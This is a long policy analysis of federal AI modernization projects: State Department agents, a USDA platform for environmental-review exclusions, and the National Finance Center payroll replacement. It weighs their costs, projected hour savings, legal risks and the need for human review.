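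The essay is more persuasive about the third use of the new money, a plan for employees to build their own agents. That plan depends on people who know both the work and the software. The essay's author was one of them, having spent nearly four years using Microsoft's tools to improve the management of a foreign aid portfolio, and was about to start a technology fellowship before resigning in June 2025.

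Agents that connect to dozens of old systems also need technicians who understand those systems. Under the heading "Further Fracturing State's Broken IT Systems", the Foreign Service Journal (2025) published an account by a diplomatic technology officer whose position State cut after the officer had spent 12 years abroad. One account can't show how much technical knowledge State lost, but a department that plans to put agents on top of older systems should want to keep such employees.

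Fortune (2025) reported that the department defended the layoffs as a way to modernize diplomacy and shrink a bloated bureaucracy. Its technology officials respond to the concern about skills by citing training and StateChat's popularity, which Ritualo said had built trust and prepared employees for agents. *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, Nextgov/FCW's summary of a webcast sponsored by technology vendors, says State had trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI by October 2026. Romano said State was not trying to replace anybody and wanted agents to "buy back experts' time", since nobody was hiring thousands more people to do the work.

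State needs specialists who can find out why an agent has changed the wrong record, and training 55,000 people to use a chatbot does not replace them. Posilkin seems to agree in general, saying that modernization programs still need "really strong humans in the room" to manage them. State may have enough such specialists left for a few carefully chosen agents, but it is less likely to have enough to supervise whatever its employees decide to build.

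### The promise and the results so far

Once the agents are fully running, the fund expects them to free over 100,000 hours of work a year at the help desk and in policy teams, Will reported. It values that time at about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. If the savings stay near 100,000 hours, that is at least three times the value per hour it assumed for StateChat.

100,000 hours equals about 48 full-time jobs. It is about one-twentieth of what the fund projects for StateChat in 2026, though this project costs almost as much. The lower number may be a good sign, because an estimate for particular teams is easier to test than one for the whole workforce, and a help desk already records how many requests it receives and how long they take.

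The estimate isn't obviously too high. If agents saved help-desk staff 10 minutes on each request, they would save 100,000 hours a year over 600,000 requests. That is seven to eight requests for each of State's 80,000 employees. Any time saved by policy teams would be additional. If staff spent an average of four minutes a request checking and correcting the agents' work, the net help-desk saving would fall to 60,000 hours.

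The fund says the project will use commercial products but does not name them in its announcement. Some clues come from StateChat, which used technology from Palantir and Microsoft, according to a 2025 Reuters report. StateChat ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 until President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to remove Anthropic's tools. State then switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Employees with custom GPTs that ran on Claude had until March 6, about a week after the order, to switch to another approved model.

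A switch like that would be more disruptive for agents. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so State would have to test every agent again before letting it change records. It would first have to find all the agents that employees had built themselves.

No results from the agent project had appeared by December 5, 2026, five months after it started. State's playbook allows four to six months for adding complex features such as agents and another six to eight weeks to assess their impact, so the first useful results would come in early 2027 at the soonest. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable extended Trump's change of terminology to the department's emails, speeches and websites, so the next update on the project may use "super intelligence" instead of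 "AI".

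## Agriculture: one platform for environmental reviews

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) has to consider the environmental effects of many small decisions, such as whether to lend a farmer money for a well. With $10 million from the fund, it plans to merge ten review systems into one platform and use AI to identify applications that qualify for the fastest kind of review. The AI has a much narrower job than State's agents, but its mistakes may be harder to undo, because a drained wetland may take years to recover while a supervisor can cancel an incorrect leave slip in a minute.

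### Three levels of review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they act. An agency may approve a damaging project, even when a less harmful option exists, if it has properly considered the damage. Many disputes are therefore about how much study is enough.

The lightest form of review is a categorical exclusion, for types of actions that normally have no significant environmental effect, such as repaving a campground parking lot. The agency doesn't have to do a full study for these. If no exclusion fits, the agency writes an environmental assessment when it expects no significant effects or is unsure. If it expects significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement, which compares the project with its alternatives. USDA's rules limit an impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for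 an extraordinarily complex project.

Under the current online federal regulations, eCFR's *National Environment Policy Act* (2026), an official first looks for an exclusion that covers the proposed action. If the agency has none, it considers borrowing one from another agency, and then creating a new one. It moves up to an assessment or an impact statement only after considering these options, so this order favors exclusions.

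The official then screens for extraordinary circumstances, which can stop the agency from relying on the exclusion. The rules list what to look for near the site, including protected species, floodplains, wetlands, drinking water sources, parks, historic buildings and tribal religious sites. One of these can rule out the exclusion only if the project would affect it and the official either knows the effect would be significant or is reasonably uncertain whether it would be. The official can sometimes still use the exclusion by changing the project, for instance by moving a pipeline away from a stream.

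In the last step, the official records the decision by signing a short finding that names the exclusion, explains why it fits, lists the resources considered and states that no extraordinary circumstances exist. For some exclusions, the official still has to make the same two determinations but doesn't have to document them for NEPA.

### Seven rulebooks become one

Until July 2025, seven USDA agencies had their own NEPA rules, the oldest from 1979. The agencies included the Forest Service, the Farm Service Agency (which lends to farmers) and Rural Development (which finances housing, utilities and businesses in rural areas). These rules supplemented government-wide rules from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office.

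CEQ withdrew its rules in early 2025, leaving USDA's agencies with regulations that supplemented rules that no longer existed. USDA replaced the seven sets of agency regulations with one department-wide rule on July 3, 2025, and made it final, with minor changes, on April 3, 2026. USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026), the notice that accompanied the final rule, also cites changes Congress made to NEPA in 2023 and a 2025 Supreme Court decision. The merger cut the volume of regulations by 66%, according to the U.S. Forest Service.

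The new rule also lets every USDA agency use the others' exclusions. The initials at the end of each exclusion's code show which agency first wrote it, but they no longer restrict who may use it. USDA agencies can also use any exclusion that one of them adopts from outside the department. The Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS), which helps farmers conserve soil and water, has adopted several. In *USDA's Natural Resources Conservation Service Adopts Categorical Exclusions*, NRCS chief Aubrey Bettencourt says the changes will keep NEPA from causing "unnecessary delays" in support for farmers and ranchers.

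A single rulebook makes a single platform much easier to build. Software that checks eligibility needs a list of exclusions, an order of steps and a test for exceptions. With seven rulebooks, the developers would have needed up to seven versions of each, and a change in one agency's rules could have broken its part of the system. In a 2025 workshop report, the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) listed inconsistent data standards, separate databases and varying templates among the barriers to using AI in permitting.

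USDA's rule also directs a senior official to centralize the department's technology and databases for NEPA documents, so the platform would help USDA comply.

The rule still lets agencies write their own guidance and choose any format for the finding, so the platform's designers will have to agree on a format. Officials also have "sole discretion" over which environmental resources to consider, so two of them could reasonably reach different answers on the same application. The designers would have to decide which answer the AI should learn from.

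### One farm loan on the platform

Suppose a farmer asks the Farm Service Agency for a loan to drill a well and put sprinklers on 70 acres of cropland. The platform's screens may look different from anything described here, but the application has to go through the steps in USDA's rules. The first is to find an exclusion, and at least five could cover some or all of this project:

| Agency that first wrote the exclusion | What it covers | Written finding required? |
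|---|---|---|
| Farm Service Agency | Loans with construction or ground disturbance planned | No |
| Rural Development | New wells for farm use, usually on land already disturbed | No |
| Farm Service Agency | Construction of irrigation systems and wells | Yes |
| Rural Development | Irrigation for less than 80 acres, with no more than 10 acres affected by site development | Yes, and the applicant must submit environmental documents |
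| NRCS | Water conservation on existing farmland, such as irrigation pipelines | Yes |

The choice of exclusion determines how much of a record the decision leaves. Read literally, the Farm Service Agency's loan exclusion covers the whole project and requires no written finding, while its construction exclusion covers the same well and sprinklers but does require one. An AI system tuned for speed would select the loan exclusion every time. USDA should decide which exclusion takes priority rather than leave the choice to the software.

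Sharing exclusions also weakens the limits that agencies wrote into their own. If the farmer wanted to irrigate 85 acres, the project would be too big for Rural Development's irrigation exclusion. But the Farm Service Agency's construction exclusion has no acreage limit, and any USDA agency can use it.

Much of the next stage needs only ordinary software, forms and map data. The platform can check that the application is complete, locate the field and compare it with maps of floodplains, wetlands, protected habitat and registered historic sites. AI would be more useful for reading the farmer's description, where it might find a mention of a storage pond that the form leaves out.

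Suppose the map shows a wetland 300 yards from the well. That alone is not an extraordinary circumstance. An official has to judge whether pumping would lower the wetland's water level, which depends on the soil, the depth of the well and how much the farmer will pump in a dry summer. The rules let officials use any reliable data and require new research only if it is essential to the choice and affordable, so the official may have to decide without a study of the local groundwater. Asking the farmer to move the well might settle the question faster than any analysis.

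A site may contain something important even if the map shows nothing there. A search will not find an unrecorded burial site, and a database may list a rare plant only where a botanist has looked for it. Local staff may know things the map leaves out, such as which fields flood or where a tribe holds ceremonies.

The platform could then draft the finding for the official to sign. But the rules require "interdisciplinary review" to inform the finding, which normally means that people from different specialties look at the project. It is difficult to see how they could do that in "near real time", the speed the fund promises for most fast-track applications. The department may plan to process only the simplest applications that quickly, or it may count a set of automatic map checks as the review, which would be harder to defend.

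Another provision, which lets officials rely on an earlier decision if the new project and its surroundings are substantially the same, may explain how the platform could work so fast. If a neighbor got a loan for a similar well last year, the software could find that decision in seconds. This would be a good use of AI, but it could also repeat an error across a whole county. Even if each decision is right on its own, ten similar wells could together draw down an aquifer that one would barely affect.

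The farmer may still have to wait after the NEPA decision because the Endangered Species Act, the National Historic Preservation Act and the Clean Water Act have separate requirements, some of which involve consulting other offices. USDA's policy is to conduct these reviews at the same time where possible, but the platform can't make another agency respond.

### Two ways to be wrong

The AI could fast-track an application that needed closer study, or it could hold up one that qualified for fast-tracking. If it wrongly clears the farmer's well, the wetland may dry out, and a court could stop the project after the farmer has spent the loan. If it wrongly holds the application back, an employee may lose an hour checking it. But if the employee trusts the AI and orders a full environmental assessment, the farmer could miss a planting season.

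If a needless check costs $500 in staff time and delay, and a wrongly cleared project does an average of $50,000 in damage, the platform should refer an application to a person whenever the chance that it doesn't qualify is above about 1% ($500 divided by $50,000). The threshold should be lower for projects that could do more harm, such as logging. A single threshold for every kind of application would either delay fence repairs unnecessarily or clear too many timber sales without review by a person.

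Needless delays are also easier to notice than wrongful clearances, because a delayed farmer calls the office. A wrongly cleared project may cause no visible harm for years, and by then people may not connect the harm with the loan. If USDA adjusts the AI mainly in response to complaints, it will gradually make the system more lenient. To find wrongful clearances, staff would have to review a random sample of cleared applications, including some that require no written finding.

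### What the 1.8 million hours rest on

The fund forecasts savings of 1.8 million labor hours a year, equal to about 865 full-time jobs. It also expects about 78% of fast-track applications to go through almost immediately. Will reported that such reviews previously took weeks or months.

The Army Corps of Engineers received $7.1 million in June 2026 for a similar project to connect its review steps and automate routine tasks with AI. The Corps expects to save more than 42,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 21 full-time jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting*. USDA promises to save about 43 times as many hours with 1.4 times the money.

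USDA could still be right if it handles far more applications. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *NEPATEC2.0* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of more than 100,000 NEPA documents a year across the federal government. Even if all of them came from USDA, the platform would have to save 18 hours on each to reach its target. But the estimate may miss many of the decisions that need no NEPA document, and USDA's programs make a lot of routine loans and payments. If the platform saved four hours per application, it would need 450,000 applications a year, which is a large number but not an absurd one for a department with so many farm programs.

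Will's report doesn't say how many applications there are, how long each one takes now, or whose labor the figure counts. If "labor hours" includes work by farmers and their consultants, the total could be realistic, but most of the savings would not appear in USDA's budget.

The date of the baseline may matter even more. In April 2026, USDA said it had cut review timelines by up to 80% since July 2025, before it had the new platform. A review that took ten weeks under the old rules might now take two, so the platform could save at most two weeks. The words "used to take" suggest that the fund compared the platform with the older, slower process. If so, it credited the platform with time that the new rules had already saved.

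The 78% figure applies only to fast-track applications, and the other 22% of those would still take longer. It also doesn't show how many applications qualify for the fast track. USDA could meet the target partly by fast-tracking applications that would previously have needed an assessment. The department should publish the number of applications and the median time at each level of review, before and after the platform starts.

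### The federal permitting plan

USDA's platform is part of a wider effort. In an April 2025 memorandum on updating permitting technology, President Trump told agencies to use more technology in environmental reviews. CEQ then issued an action plan and a data standard. The standard gives agencies common labels for information such as a project's location and type of review, so that one agency's software can read another's records. The fund's July 2026 permitting call was for agencies carrying out the action plan.

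Broadband Breakfast's *White House Pushes AI Tools To Speed Federal Permitting* reports that CEQ's chair, Katherine Scarlett, linked the technology to wider use of exclusions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which funds broadband, already uses electronic review tools together with exclusions to advance its projects. This is probably the closest existing model for USDA's plan.

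The Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates approvals for large projects, has paid for several such tools. It awarded about $14 million in June 2026 and another $5.85 million in August. The Army Corps received about half of the June money, and the Coast Guard received $4.8 million. Bloomberg Government quotes a complaint that agencies could have replaced PDFs with digital forms a decade ago. If that is right, agencies could get some of the promised savings from well-designed forms without AI.

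USDA has also tried something similar before. The Permitting Council (2024) gave Rural Development $1.9 million for a Rapid Environmental Approval Portal, a tool for spotting likely exclusions early. If that portal is among the ten systems USDA is about to merge, the new project will replace a tool that is about two years old, though it could reuse the work. Rural Development should know how often the portal identified the right exclusion, which would be better evidence for the new project than a forecast.

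### How well AI handles environmental reviews

Published tests of AI on environmental reviews mostly measure other tasks, such as drafting documents and answering questions about them. In the most demanding of these tests, *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues gave AI agents 102 assignments based on real environmental impact statements. For each assignment, an agent had to read the source material and write a section, which other AI models graded from 1 to 5 against a checklist written by specialists.

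The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 3.75 overall, between "partially correct" and "mostly correct." It scored 4.54 for clarity but only 3.47 for accuracy, so human reviewers may trust a well-written draft more than they should. Specialists who graded 25 of the assignments gave Claude Code a higher average, 4.10, but they saw only the best of several drafts for each assignment. They complained of missing detail, misplaced data and wrong citations.

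These scores are out of date. The agents used models from 2025, and the paper notes that all three companies had since released better ones. Today's models would probably score higher, but the checks are still needed. In PNNL's June announcement, *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026), Acharya said the systems "still require human oversight".

An earlier test shows how quickly such results become outdated. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024), five models answered 1,590 questions about nine impact statements, one of them nearly 900 pages long. The models scored about 60% to 66% when they had the document, and up to 81% when they had only the relevant passage. GPT-4 did slightly worse with the document than without it, although the researchers had to truncate long documents to fit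 them into some models. About half the questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would have earned a fair score.

Those numbers are not a fair measure of current models, but the advantage of supplying the right passage is relevant to USDA. Its AI will need to read a few pages of exclusions and the facts of one application, which is much easier than reading a 900-page impact statement. Getting those facts right will be the hard part, especially when they are not in any document.

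PNNL has also built PermitAI, a set of AI tools for environmental reviews, and lists USDA among the agencies that are testing it or preparing to. PNNL's slide presentation, *PermitAI*, claims a 94% time saving on sorting public comments, an efficiency gain of around 50% in researching past reviews, and a reduction of up to 15% in drafting time. The drafting figure is specialists' estimate of what the agents could save. OpenAI, a partner in the study, put that saving at 1 to 5 hours per subsection. PNNL is looking for commercial partners for PermitAI, so it has a reason to present the results favorably. Still, it is believable that the tools save more time on sorting than on drafting, which is encouraging for USDA because its AI will mostly sort applications.

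PNNL lists "preparing categorical exclusion evaluations" among PermitAI's functions, but it does not appear to have a public test for deciding whether a project qualifies for an exclusion, which is the task USDA has in mind. None of its seven tests, which PNNL describes as covering "the full permitting lifecycle", covers that decision. They cover skills such as answering questions, extracting facts and sorting comments.

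USDA could build such a test from its own files. Staff would remove the decisions from a few thousand old applications, run the AI on them and count both kinds of error. The files would need to include applications for which officials had required an assessment, because an AI tested only on approved exclusions could get a perfect score by approving everything. Specialists would also need to recheck some of the old decisions for mistakes.

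The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, an advocacy group, is particularly concerned about mistakes in old documents. Its *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* reports that PermitAI does not track whether a court found a document inadequate or whether its information is outdated. An AI that learns from those documents could repeat their errors faster. The criticism is fair, and agencies could address much of it by labeling the documents that courts have rejected. PermitAI also does not determine whether a project complies with all the relevant environmental laws.

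Documented errors in completed AI-assisted reviews are harder to find than warnings about them. Agencies may have caught the errors, or outsiders may be unable to tell which reviews used AI. The Alaska group wants agencies to disclose which ones did. *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, warns businesses that AI may introduce errors and that opponents of a project may use the agency's reliance on AI against it. The firm notes that the Interior Department's plans for AI call for keeping a "human in the loop".

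### Objections to wider exclusions

The platform will also speed up whatever USDA's rules allow, and many people object to those rules. The department received about 6,075 comments on the interim rule, of which roughly 5,020 were identical form letters. Critics wrote that the rule does not ensure a full evaluation of environmental effects and gives the public too small a role in the process. They also expected confusion because each department would write its own version of rules that CEQ used to set for all of them. Some objected that USDA had put the rule into effect before asking for comments.

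USDA replied that its old rules no longer had a basis and that waiting could have halted projects across the department. It also considers the new rule a matter of internal procedure, which agencies can change without asking for comments first. The department made some edits in response to the comments but still concluded that it needed the new rule. Supporters, including people who had spent years trying to get timber and energy projects approved, agreed that the old process was too slow.

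Both sides have a point, because the exclusions cover very different activities. Few people would want a study before a farmer repairs a fence. But other exclusions on the same list allow the Forest Service to log up to 70 acres of live trees, or up to 250 acres of dead and dying ones. *USDA advances fast-track rules for logging, forest thinning* (Heller, 2026) reports that the final rule will also shorten public comment periods in some cases and could speed up logging in national forests. For such projects, a neighbor or a hiking club may know something that maps don't show, and they have no chance to mention it if the decision is made in near real time.

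USDA could answer much of this objection and still keep the platform. It could let the software clear repairs and routine loans, send every logging project to a specialist, and post every decision online, including those that need no written finding. Posting decisions would cost little once all the agencies used the same system, and it would let outsiders look for wrongly cleared projects, which applicants' complaints will never reveal.

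### What courts will accept

Opponents can still sue, but the Supreme Court has made it harder for them to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal review for not looking closely enough at the drilling and refining the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and told judges to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions.

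In the notice for its interim rule, USDA (2025) quoted the Court's complaint that NEPA had grown from "a modest procedural requirement" into a "substantive roadblock". The Court also said intrusive judges had led agencies to write ever longer studies for fear of lawsuits. USDA could reasonably conclude from the decision that it can now do shorter reviews with less legal risk.

A court could still reject what the AI produces. If an official lists the maps checked and explains why pumping would not harm the wetland, a judge has reasoning to defer to. An AI score with no explanation gives the judge much less. For the same reason, decisions that need no written finding could be the hardest to defend, even if they were correct. Saving the platform's inputs and the official's reasons for every application would take little effort and make decisions easier to defend.

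Few of the NEPA cases that courts decide involve categorical exclusions. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) counted 32 substantive NEPA rulings in 2025, and only two involved an exclusion. The agency won both. The low number may mean that most excluded projects are harmless, or that people seldom learn about them in time to sue.

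## Agriculture: replacing the federal payroll system

USDA also runs the National Finance Center (NFC) in New Orleans, which pays more than 590,000 federal employees every two weeks, including staff at the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. The fund has committed $52.3 million to replacing the NFC's payroll system. *Stabilizing and Modernizing the National Finance Center's Operations* (2023), a National Academy of Public Administration review that the NFC commissioned, estimated that a replacement would cost $200 million to $300 million. The award therefore probably covers only part of the replacement, or a smaller project than the one estimated in 2023.

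### What the center does each pay period

USDA set up the National Finance Center (NFC) in 1973 to handle its own payroll, and other agencies began joining in the 1980s. The center's *NFC Overview* describes a payroll of about $3 billion every two weeks for the 661,000 employees it covered at the time.

Suppose a federal firefighter works 80 regular hours and 12 hours of overtime. The hours are first entered in a time and attendance system. The center offers two of these and also accepts records from agencies' own systems. The payroll system then looks up the firefighter's pay plan, grade and location, and calculates the pay for those hours. It also updates the firefighter's leave balance, adding leave earned in that period and subtracting any taken.

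The center then deducts taxes, retirement and insurance. It pays the firefighter what remains, sends the withheld money to the tax authorities and others who are owed it, and files the tax reports. It also produces accounting records for the firefighter's agency. The schedule is tight enough that a failure lasting several days could delay paychecks. For one pay period in fall 2026, the National Finance Center's *The Right Choice for Shared Services* listed a first processing run on a Thursday and a second the next day.

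The center also has to correct old paychecks. If the paperwork for a promotion arrives three pay periods late and the raise is $2 an hour, the employee is owed $480 for 240 regular hours. The center must also recalculate any overtime from those weeks, along with the tax and retirement contributions. The National Finance Center's *System Acronyms and Definitions* lists a separate application for these historical adjustments. A new payroll system therefore needs past rules and records as well as current ones.

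### Fifty years of pay rules

USDA's *NFC Forward Program RFI* (2025), a request for information from software companies, lists about 60 applications that the center built over 50 years. The core system has to handle 70 federal pay plans and 30 retirement codes, plus special rules for groups such as law enforcement officers and firefighters. If every pay plan could go with every retirement code, testing would have to cover 2,100 combinations. Many probably never occur, but someone has to find out which ones do.

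The center also tailors its services to more than 170 customers, which have from 200 to over 200,000 employees each, so two agencies may both be right to handle the same situation differently.

Small details can cause widespread payroll errors. For most salaried federal employees, the hourly rate is the annual salary divided by 2,087 and rounded to the nearest cent. A $60,000 salary works out to $28.75 an hour, or $2,300 for 80 hours. A program that rounded only at the end would pay $2,299.95. This five-cent error and others like it would give thousands of people the wrong pay every payday, and the totals would not match the agencies' books.

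Payroll rules also keep changing. In 2022 the center had to add a $15 minimum wage for federal employees, a new kind of bereavement leave and a tax change for student loan payments. While developers build the new system, they will have to make every such change in both the old system and the new one.

Much of the old system is written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. People interviewed by the National Academy of Public Administration called it "spaghetti code" because it is so tangled that a programmer can't easily tell what a change will affect. It is also poorly documented, so it can be hard to tell whether an odd-looking line is a mistake or carries out an old agreement with one agency. Some customers were still waiting for changes they had requested at least six years earlier.

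### What makes the system "high risk"

The fund calls the payroll system "high risk" because a breakdown or cyberattack could stop paychecks and benefits for hundreds of thousands of people. The panel considered COBOL the biggest constraint, because there were too few people to maintain it. In 2023 the hardware was under warranty, vendors still supported the operating software, and USDA had moved the system to a newer department-wide platform three years earlier.

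The staffing figures support that view. In April 2023, 18 of the 60 jobs in the center's mainframe programming group were vacant. When the center got permission to fill ten technical jobs, it had to extend the application deadline because too few qualified people applied. Roughly 38% of its workforce could already retire, and the center expected that share to reach 59% by 2028. These figures are more than three years old, and later hiring may have reduced the shortage.

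The fund's phrase about programmers "with knowledge of the aging code" seems to refer to people who remember details such as why the center calculates one agency's night pay in a particular way. They are much harder to replace than people who only know COBOL, which a good programmer can learn.

The center also had security problems. USDA's inspector general had found vulnerabilities in its systems, and some systems had only provisional approval to operate.

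Still, as of 2023 the NFC had never missed a payroll, even after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. When a tornado destroyed its building in 2017, it resumed critical operations at a backup site within 12 hours. But a backup site can't replace the people who understand the code. The National Academy of Public Administration found that no other organization could readily take over the center's customers, so waiting for the system to fail would be a poor plan.

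### What $52.3 million could buy

The fund has promised a cloud-based platform "built around artificial intelligence and automation", but Will's article does not name the product or the tasks the AI will perform. The article also gives no dates for moving agencies onto it and no plan for running the old and new systems in parallel. GSA's agreement with USDA should cover some of this in its payment milestones.

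The panel's review compared several estimates, which differ by a factor of about 12:

| Estimate | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's early figure for moving the NFC's mainframe to the cloud | More than $50 million | The panel could not validate it |
| A replacement for the Office of Personnel Management's trust fund system | $72 million | The system does a different job, and the project ran late and over budget |
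| A new payroll system at the Interior Department | $200 million or more | It covers about a third as many employees and leaves out costs such as training and moving data |
| The NFC's own 2011 study, in 2023 dollars | $615–617 million | It predates most cloud services and includes some operating costs |
| The panel's conclusion | $200–300 million | It is a rough estimate without a system design |

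The $52.3 million award is close to the vendor's figure, the lowest of the five. Moving the existing programs to the cloud would be relatively cheap, but the NFC would still depend on people who understand the old code. The move would also fit poorly with the fund's description of a platform built around AI.

The award may pay for only the first stage. The National Academy of Public Administration listed the Department of Housing and Urban Development's mainframe migration at $175 million. GAO lists a TMF investment of $13.9 million in a project of the same name. If both figures cover the same work, the fund paid about 8% of the cost. The NFC would have to find $150 million to $250 million elsewhere, based on the panel's estimate.

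The project may also be narrower than USDA's earlier plans. In January 2025 the department wanted a partner to supply an integrated human resources and payroll service. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since hired a company to supply the human resources part to the whole government, which could leave USDA with a smaller and cheaper payroll project.

AI has also made reading and rewriting old code much cheaper since 2023, but it has probably done less to reduce the cost of training 170 customers and cleaning up their records. The most likely explanation seems to be a narrower project combined with a first-stage award. USDA should still publish the full expected cost so customers know what they may have to pay later.

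Repayment will be difficult because the center relies on customers' fees and normally gets no appropriation from Congress. If it had to repay the full $52.3 million over five years, it would owe about $10.5 million a year, or about $18 for each employee whose pay it processes. It may add a surcharge of up to 4% for capital improvements, which would raise up to about $6 million a year based on its 2023 budget of about $152 million. The rest would have to come from lower operating costs or higher fees.

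Operating costs should eventually fall. Running the mainframe cost about $22 million in fiscal 2022, so the savings from switching it off could more than cover the repayments if the new system is cheap to run. But the center can't switch it off until the last agency has moved, so for some time customers may have to pay for the old system, the new one and the debt at the same time.

The cost is also spread over fewer employees. USDA put the number at 680,000 in January 2025, while the National Finance Center's *Payroll/Personnel System*, last reviewed in February 2026, gives 590,000. The two figures may not count exactly the same people, but a 13% drop would noticeably raise the fixed cost per employee.

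### Where AI would help

AI could be most useful before the new system starts paying employees. A model could read thousands of pages of COBOL, describe what each routine does and match it to the regulation behind it. For the firefighter's overtime, it might find five places in the code that affect the rate, including one missing from the documentation. A payroll specialist would then decide which of the five are real rules and which are obsolete code. The model can explain what the code does, but perhaps only a retired employee remembers why it was written. The panel suggested bringing retirees back to document the code, and the NFC should do that before it relies on AI explanations.

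AI would also be useful for testing because it could generate thousands of unusual cases, such as an employee who changes agencies, moves to another state and takes unpaid leave in one pay period. Ordinary software could then run each case through the old and new systems and flag differences for investigation, so the AI would not need to know the correct result.

AI could also flag paychecks that seem wrong, such as one that is twice the usual amount. The center already has software that analyzes payroll transactions automatically, so AI would have to improve on that. False alarms could be a problem. If the AI wrongly flagged 1% of 590,000 paychecks and each took ten minutes to check, the work would fill the time of about 12 employees every pay period.

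Generative AI is poorly suited to the pay calculation itself. It can give different answers to the same question, while a payroll system must give the same answer every time for the same hours, records and rules. Otherwise the center could not explain a deduction to an employee, repeat the calculation for an auditor or correct a paycheck from last year. Even an AI that was right 99.9% of the time would make 590 mistakes every payday, or more than 15,000 a year.

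AI can still help write the program that calculates pay, as long as the finished program follows fixed rules and people test it thoroughly. The phrase "built around artificial intelligence" could describe that use of AI or a chatbot that answers questions about pay. It would be worrying only if it meant that an AI model calculates the pay itself.

### Running two payrolls at once

The safest way to test a new payroll system is to run it alongside the old one. Both systems process the same time records, but only the old one pays people. Staff compare the results down to the cent and investigate every difference.

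Suppose the old and new payroll systems calculate the same pay for 9,800 of an agency's 10,000 employees. The 200 differences may come from three or four rules, perhaps including one about holiday pay. Developers fix the new system and run the comparison again. Sometimes the old system is wrong, and the agency has to decide whether to correct years of paychecks or copy the mistake for now.

One successful comparison is not enough, because some rules apply only at certain times. The test should include January, when annual raises and new tax tables usually take effect, and the preparation of year-end tax forms. It should also include promotions processed late and other corrections, which are easy to leave out because they involve old data.

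The National Academy of Public Administration estimated that keeping the old system available during the changeover would cost $20 million to $22 million a year. Two years would cost at least three-quarters as much as the TMF award, although customers' fees already pay for the old system. This expense creates pressure to shorten the changeover.

Moving a few small agencies with common pay plans first would make sense. A department like Homeland Security, which has many law enforcement officers, should probably move late, after the NFC has tested their special rules on smaller groups. The NFC will get little of the savings until those large customers move.

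### How payroll fits into HR 2.0

HR 2.0 is OPM's plan to replace more than 100 personnel systems with one for about two million civilian employees. The fund says the new payroll system's "foundation" will be built on HR 2.0. It also says OPM endorsed the payroll plan's fit with HR 2.0 and promised to coordinate milestones. That endorsement is not evidence that $52.3 million is enough or that the new system will calculate pay correctly.

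A personnel system records information about an employee, including job, grade and workplace, and a payroll system uses it to calculate pay. According to GovCon Wire, the award notice for OPM's new platform covers payroll "integration" and time and attendance. *GPS Federal Practice / How to Use This Site*, a page by Deloitte, one of the subcontractors, lists the NFC separately as one of five payroll providers. So the NFC will probably still calculate the firefighter's paycheck, using the grade and hours that HR 2.0 sends it.

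That makes the word "foundation" ambiguous. The NFC could run its payroll on the same vendor's software as HR 2.0, or it could buy a different product and connect the two. Sharing software might make the two systems easier to connect, but it would also make the payroll of 590,000 people more dependent on one company.

OPM has had trouble getting HR 2.0 started. In May 2025 it chose the software company Workday without a competition, but FedScoop reported that the award did not move forward. OPM then planned a competition for a ten-year contract. Washington Technology's *OMB, OPM pitch new governmentwide HR system* (2025) describes a memo directing agencies to pause their own personnel system purchases unless OMB and OPM approved an exception for a critical and urgent need. The pause could have covered a payroll replacement that included personnel software, so USDA had a good reason to get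 OPM's support early.

OPM awarded the contract to Oracle in June 2026 (Wakeman 2026, *OPM's long-planned HR overhaul moves ahead with $396M award to Oracle*). FedManager's *Administration Sets Updated Timeline for Unified Federal HR System* had reported that the award could come as early as January and that OPM wanted the system fully in place by fiscal 2028. OPM's *Creating Federal HR 2.0 by Consolidating Core Human Capital Management* scheduled one wave of agencies to start in fiscal 2026 and a second in fiscal 2027. The award came less than four months before fiscal 2026 ended, so the first wave had little time to start as planned. OPM does not seem to have published a revised schedule.

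If HR 2.0 is delayed, the NFC could connect the new payroll system to its current personnel software, EmpowHR, but it would have to redo the work when agencies move to Oracle. Alternatively, it could wait for HR 2.0 and depend longer on the old COBOL system. Building one standard connection that either personnel system can use would reduce the duplicated work, though agencies would still have to test their data twice.

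The center planned to upgrade EmpowHR in four years, but by 2023 the work had already taken seven, which suggests the payroll replacement could also run late.

### What happened to earlier projects

The fund has already tried once to replace the NFC's payroll system, through NewPay. *Ushering in the future of government pay* (Route Fifty, 2020) explains that NewPay was meant to eliminate the COBOL systems at four payroll providers, including the NFC. The project began in February 2019, and *GSA Begins Standardization of Processing Payroll with Launch of NewPay* (Haseltine, 2020) announced its launch in November 2020. The board received the final update on the project eight months later.

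By then, GSA had configured NewPay for 65 pay plans and finished testing 12 of the most common ones. Those 12 may have covered most employees, but a new system is more likely to go wrong on the rare plans. GSA repaid the full $7.3 million. The Technology Modernization Fund now lists the project as inactive, with no delay or cost overrun, while GAO lists it as canceled. The fund's delay and overrun labels don't show that agencies never got the payroll system they were promised.

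NewPay lacked the money and a firm date for moving agencies. The NFC has one advantage over NewPay because it already serves its customers and can plan their moves itself. But its project also depends on the timing of a government-wide program, and customers may again struggle to find money for data cleanup and training.

The National Academy of Public Administration counted at least three failed attempts to modernize the NFC in the years before 2023. Each lacked something basic, such as a clear plan, good project management or technical expertise. The academy's panel made 16 recommendations covering leadership, customers, staff, technology and funding. It advised the center to spend about two years stabilizing its systems and another two planning its long-term future, and to replace the mainframe only when it had the staff and money.

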